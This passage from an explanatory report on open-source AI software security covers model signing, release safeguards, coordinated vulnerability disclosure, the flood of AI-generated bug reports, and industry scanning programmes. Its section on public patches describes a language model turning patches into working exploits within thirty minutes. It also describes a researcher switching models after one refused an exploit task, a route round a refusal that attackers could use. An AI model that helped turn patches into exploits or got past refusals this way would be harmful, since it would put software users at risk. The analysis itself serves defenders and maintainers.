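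The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, has published guidance on adopting such signatures. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes its three stages. An organisation first signs its models so that others can detect unauthorised changes. It then links signatures to record which model came from which. Finally, it adds structured attestations and rules that control which models it will use.

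The volunteers who fine-tuned a medical model in the earlier example could sign their weights and link them to the original company's signature. Users could then confirm that nobody had altered the volunteers' files, but would still have to trust the volunteers about which model they started from and what data they used.

A signature also doesn't make a model safe to load or use. A signed pickle file can still run commands, and a publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned model. OASIS Open promises "reduced security risk" in its announcement but gives no example of an attack that model signing has prevented. Signing is most useful against someone who replaces a file after publication, and none of the attacks on LiteLLM or Ultralytics worked that way.

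### What volunteer projects can copy

BerriAI, the small company behind LiteLLM, has resources that most volunteer projects lack. In March it brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. By October it had a director of security and staff it could wake to take down the container images. LiteLLM reports that Trail of Bits has since reviewed its code through the Patch the Planet programme. The company also runs a private registry for enterprise customers, who were not affected in October, but users of the free edition did not have that protection.

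The cheapest lessons carry over to projects of any size:

- **Revoke exposed keys immediately.** Deleting the file is not enough, because someone may already have copied the key.
- **Delete old upload tokens after adopting trusted publishing.** Otherwise, an attacker can ignore the new method and use the old one.
- **Pin the tools that the release workflow runs**, including security scanners.
- **Give each automated tool its own account with limited rights.** An experiment should never hold a token from the owner's account.
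- **Give at least two people the ability to withdraw a release.** They should preferably live in different time zones.

The last item has a drawback, because each additional account with these rights is another one attackers could steal. A hardware security key reduces the risk from a stolen password, but it would not have helped in October, when the attacker used a token that had already passed the login check.

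A lone maintainer has no second person to approve a release, so PyPI suggests a weaker alternative in which the workflow waits for the maintainer to approve each upload on GitHub. This can stop an attacker who has tampered with a build tool or started a release without permission, but not one who has taken over the maintainer's account.

An assessor who checked only for signed releases and trusted publishing would have passed LiteLLM on the morning of 21 October. The project had added OpenSSF's Scorecard, but Scorecard can't detect an unrevoked key. A better assessor would also ask who can override the release rules, when the project last relaxed them, and whether someone has confirmed that every key known to have leaked has been revoked. Volunteers could answer in a few lines, but they would have to answer the last question privately, because a public list of leaked keys not yet revoked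 would help attackers.

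## Handling vulnerability reports with few maintainers

A release that users can verify may still contain flaws. Most projects ask anyone who finds one to follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. According to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some projects now receive hundreds at once.

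### From a private report to a public advisory

The records of Cohttp, an OCaml package for building web servers, show the usual steps in handling a vulnerability report, with dates. A volunteer AI project would go through the same process, although Cohttp isn't an AI package.

1. **Private report.** A researcher told the OCaml security team about a path traversal flaw on 11 August 2026.
2. **Triage.** A maintainer reproduces the problem, checks it against the threat model, looks for duplicates and judges the severity.
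3. **Fix.** The maintainers published their fix as a pull request on 14 August.
4. **Release and advisory.** The corrected version came out on 20 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released* (2026), credits the researcher with helping to write the fix as well as reporting the flaw.
5. **CVE number.** The catalogue entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), appeared on 29 August.

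Ideally the CVE number is ready before the release. A company that relied only on the CVE catalogue would have learned about this flaw nine days late.

Standards set deadlines for only some of these steps.

| Step | Deadline | Where a small project runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the reporter | 14 days for OpenSSF's Badge; 48 hours suggested in ETSI's guide | The only maintainer may be away |
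| Triage | None | One to eight hours for each report |
| Fix | 60 days for the Badge, once a flaw of medium or higher severity is public | The person who knows the code may have left |
| CVE number | None for the project | GitHub can take three to four weeks to assign one |
| Publication | By convention, 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that is sooner | The details may come out before the fix is ready |

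The publication convention comes from researchers, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows it in its disclosure policy. A company with 24 hours to send its legally required warning will probably want quick answers from the maintainers.

Larger projects can also respond late. Wiz reported serious flaws in the programming language PHP on 24 August 2026. The PHP project acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released fixes on 21 October, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. The acknowledgement took 28 days, twice the Badge's limit, but the fixes arrived well within 90 days.

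A project can't control the delay in getting CVE numbers. *Security and Vendor response* (Saini) notes that GitHub, which assigns many of them, made more than 6,000 advisory decisions a month between March and May 2026 and still couldn't keep up with requests. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, now sometimes publishes fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of a number.

### More reports, and better ones

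In 2025 maintainers complained mainly about "slop", plausible reports that language models had written about flaws that didn't exist. Many of the reports they receive in 2026 are correct, which makes them harder to ignore.

| Project | Number of reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| curl, a data-transfer tool | So many that it ended its paid bounty in January 2026 | Fewer than 5% legitimate in 2025 |
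| rclone | About 20 in ten years, then over 40 in one month of 2026 | About 75% contained something worth looking at |
| OpenSSL, an encryption package | From about 9 reports and enquiries a month to about 70 | No figure given |
| Linux kernel | A private list that its founder called "almost entirely unmanageable" | Many duplicates, from people using the same AI tools |

The curl percentage is the lead developer's estimate, reported by Axios. The rclone figures come from the project's maintainer, quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine collected the OpenSSL and Linux accounts.

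OpenSSF estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a report. At that rate, evaluating rclone's 40 reports would take 40 to 320 hours, not counting the time to write fixes. At four hours each, they would take one developer a month of full-time work.

Comparable figures for AI packages are scarce. vLLM publishes advisories, but these show only the reports that its maintainers accepted. For example, NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, lists a critical flaw that let people use a vLLM server without the required key. It affected every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. An integrator can use this listing to decide whether to update, but it doesn't show how many false reports the maintainers had to read. vLLM and llama.cpp are popular and easy to scan, so they have probably seen a similar rise.

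### Bounty programmes

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. Huntr, the best-known bounty platform for open-source AI packages, stopped accepting reports about these packages on 30 June 2026. It now runs competitions in which people attack AI systems it controls. Huntr says a major reason for the change was to ease the burden on maintainers.

Huntr locked all remaining reports on 31 July and said it would keep unprocessed ones private and do no more work on them. It advised maintainers to export their records and move to another channel, such as GitHub's private advisories. A maintainer who missed that notice could lose the only record of a real flaw. Huntr kept open its separate programme for flaws in model file formats.

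The Internet Bug Bounty, which several large software companies fund, also paused submissions. It had allotted 80% of its payouts to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). That split made more sense when finding a flaw took an expert several weeks. Paying a bounty only after the project accepts a fix would discourage unchecked reports, though maintainers would still have to review the patches.

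Closing a bounty also means that some skilled researchers will spend their time elsewhere. GitHub has kept its programme but asks for better evidence. Its *Raising the bar* tells researchers that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones.

### Advice for overloaded maintainers

OpenSSF's May 2026 guide, written with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), recommends that a project publish a private way to report flaws, the evidence a report must contain, a policy on AI-written contributions, and a threat model. The threat model should list uses that the project doesn't support. For example, if Ray's maintainers state that they don't defend clusters open to the internet, they can cite that statement to close a report about such a cluster.

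The guide asks reporters for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the attack), a proposed patch, and a test that stops the flaw from returning. CNCF reports that some proofs sent to maintainers didn't compile, and others attacked code copied out of the project, which often means nobody can exploit the flaw in the real program.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) offers advice from people who report vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates is the easiest part to automate, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. Judging severity is harder because models rate everything as critical unless someone tells them otherwise. When Trail of Bits' engineers gave their models the security documentation for PyCA, a group of Python encryption packages, the models raised far fewer false alarms. A few pages of documentation could therefore save a volunteer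 many hours if the people who send reports use it.

Maintainers can also use AI to triage reports. CNCF suggests giving an AI model the project's threat model and the report, then asking which part of the threat model the flaw would compromise. But Walton (2026) points out in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, that a project that lets AI sort reports needs a thorough set of tests to catch its mistakes. Pasting a confidential report into an online service also gives the details to another company. OpenSSF suggests running an open model on local hardware instead, but few volunteers can afford the hardware for a large one.

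### How a public patch can reveal an attack

An embargo is a period in which the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret. It protects users only if outsiders can't easily find the flaw themselves. But open-source projects often make the code for a fix public before they release a version that includes it, and anyone can read that code and work out what was wrong.

Skilled attackers have always used security patches to work out how to exploit the flaws they fix, but AI has made this much faster. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a test with React, a widely used package for building web pages. A researcher, Anand, gave a language model the code changes from several security patches and had a working attack half an hour later, where experienced engineers used to need days.

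Cohttp's fix was public for six days before the release. Willison quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who worked on that release, as saying that a website began receiving probes for the relevant type of flaw about ten minutes after a patch appeared. Automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, and a probe isn't a successful attack.

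Madhavapeddy's other experiment is stronger evidence. Madhavapeddy used AI agents and found the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, without seeing the patch. When one model refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to another, which an attacker could also do.

Public fixes can also end an embargo for everyone. In May 2026, a researcher with no inside information noticed a Linux change whose description didn't mention security, worked out the flaw it fixed, and published an attack five days before the embargo was due to end (Jericho, 2026, *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*).

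If an attacker can understand a fix in half an hour, the week of exposure in the earlier PyTorch example is a long time. PyTorch's rule of adding fixes to the main branch first is poorly suited to serious security flaws.

### Possible responses and what they cost

| Response | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter embargoes | Less time for someone else to find the flaw | Less time for volunteers to fix it |
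| Public handling from the start | More people can help, and nobody can leak a secret | Users are exposed until a fix is ready |
| Patches that reveal less | Attackers need longer to understand them | Reviewers need longer too |
| Publishing the fix and the release together | Attackers get no head start from the patch | Fewer people can test the fix beforehand |
| Early fixes for a closed group | Members are safe sooner | Everyone else waits |

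In January 2027, Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for flaws of high or critical severity to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cohttp took nine days from report to release and would have met such a deadline, while PHP took 58 days and would have missed it by four weeks.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) considers going further and handling AI-found flaws in public from the day they are reported. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project with a 90-day limit on embargoes. So many reports now arrive that people reveal secrets by accident, and public handling would let the wider community help with fixes. Colleagues objected that scanning is still slow and expensive, so other people may not find the same flaw soon. Stanley decided to keep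 embargoes but use them only where necessary.

Small projects have the most to lose from immediate publication. Holt (2026) argued in the same discussion that although a language model could find a flaw in an obscure package, that doesn't mean anyone is looking. Holt asked for at least a few days' warning before publication. This argument probably applies to an AI package with a few hundred users, but vLLM's maintainers should assume that several people will find the same flaw.

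Some maintainers might try to disguise their fixes. PentesterLab (2026) suggests reorganising the code before a security release, or removing the function an attack depends on instead of correcting one line. Both methods make patches harder to review and to copy into older versions, so they suit projects with paid engineers better than those run by a lone volunteer.

When a small project has a serious flaw, the best default seems to be for the maintainers to prepare the patch privately with the person who reported it, then publish the patch, the new version and the advisory on the same day. They shouldn't wait weeks for a CVE number, since they can add it later.

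### Outside help with finding and fixing flaws

Several companies have set up programmes to find flaws in open-source software and help fix them. The programmes differ in who learns about a flaw first.

| Programme | Who sees a flaw first | Do fixes reach the public project? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits' engineers, then the maintainers | Yes, usually as pull requests | 2,055 issues reported, 472 patches accepted |
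| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, or the partner that scans the software | Yes, if maintainers write or accept a fix | 5,087 flaws disclosed to open-source projects, 629 patched |
| Athena | The member that finds it and Chainguard, then members it chooses to tell | Planned, after members have protection | Over 40,000 vulnerabilities processed; no count of public fixes |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not settled | Members say they favour it | None on flaws or fixes |

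Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' initiative with OpenAI, lends each selected project an engineer for a week. The engineers check the findings before maintainers see them. In the first week, they privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python package for web connections, and its maintainers merged all eight fixes within hours.

Few projects can respond that fast. By early November 2026 the programme covered 72 codebases, and 67% of its reported issues still had no patch, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. So even paid engineers with the latest models find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. The page also quotes maintainers who praise the reports, though Trail of Bits chose the quotations. One maintainer contrasts them with other AI-generated reports, which the maintainer says are typically right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's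 security model.

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and publishes a running count. By June it had found many flaws, but almost none had a patch. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) criticised the company for withholding details and asking people to trust it.

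People disagree about how to interpret the figures Anthropic has since published. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with only 217 marked as fixed, or 0.6%. But most of those findings had not yet reached any maintainer. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed flaws and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%, which is still low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of figures and considers VulnCheck's criticism partly justified and partly a misreading. Outsiders also can't see what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products.

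Anthropic's newest service, OSS Scanner, moves more of the checking to maintainers. As of October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of over 29,000 possible flaws (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The service therefore sends free reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck found that curl had decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. The remaining 15 make up 44%, far above the 5% of 2025, but a volunteer who signed up would still spend much of their review time on false alarms.

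In June 2026, Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, started Athena, a coalition whose members pool the flaws they find. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members protected versions before the public learns about them. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original projects. The member that submits a flaw chooses how long the embargo lasts, so the package's maintainers may be among the last to learn of it.

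The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July, has the broader and vaguer aim of providing shared tools for protecting AI systems and agents. Its first product is a set of proposed guidelines for sharing information about incidents involving AI agents. When Infosecurity Magazine asked Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, about the alliance's goal, he was still waiting for Nvidia and the Linux Foundation to work it out. The alliance is unlikely to handle maintainers' vulnerability reports soon.

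The Linux Foundation's own programme, Akrites, is closer to what volunteers need. It requires anyone who reports a flaw to include a patch, removes duplicate reports and follows each project's embargo policy. Robinson, who also runs Akrites, estimated that 30% of the thousands of early reports were duplicates. The programme expected to start taking automated reports in September. It has no published results yet.

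### Whether paying members should get fixes first

Saini, writing for OpenUK, objects that under these arrangements, organisations that can pay get fixes to shared software first. A bank in Athena might run a corrected package while a hospital using the free version remains exposed. Saini accepts that the companies' reasoning isn't obviously wrong, since publishing a patch can help attackers before most users install it.

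Red Hat, which sells corrected packages through a similar programme called Lightwell, said in a statement on joining Nvidia's alliance that it wants to defend open source "in the open, upstream, and with maintainers in control". Lightwell submits its fixes to the original projects, which addresses the fear that companies will keep their fixes to themselves. Saini's point about timing still applies, because a fix can reach the public project weeks after paying customers have installed it.

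A closed group also has more trouble keeping flaws secret as it grows. Athena claims more than two dozen members, and anyone who can compare a corrected package with the old one may be able to find the flaw. Early access is easiest to justify when it lasts a few days and the maintainers have agreed to it. Members could show that they meet these conditions by publishing the delays, as Saini suggests.

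### What a testing body should send

The figures from curl, rclone and Patch the Planet all suggest that another long list of possible flaws would do a volunteer project little good. A testing body should send a few findings that it has confirmed, with the most dangerous first. Each report should contain:

- the exact version and commit, with a proof of concept that attacks the real package
- the part of the project's threat model that the flaw breaks
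- a severity rating with reasons, using the project's own criteria if it has any
- a patch and a test, both checked by a person
- the results of a search for duplicates among public issues and recent changes
- a note on how the testers used AI, and the name of someone who will answer questions

By the estimates in the PyTorch example, a maintainer needs an hour to read such a report and two and a half hours to review the patch. A volunteer with four hours a week can therefore handle about one finding a week. If the testing body has twenty findings, the last will wait almost five months, and someone else may well have found that vulnerability by then.

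The testing body should tell the maintainer at the start how many findings it has and how serious the worst are. The two can then agree on a pace, combine related fixes in one release, or decide that the project needs paid help. If the maintainer still can't keep up, the testing body should pay for a second reviewer before it pays for more scanning.
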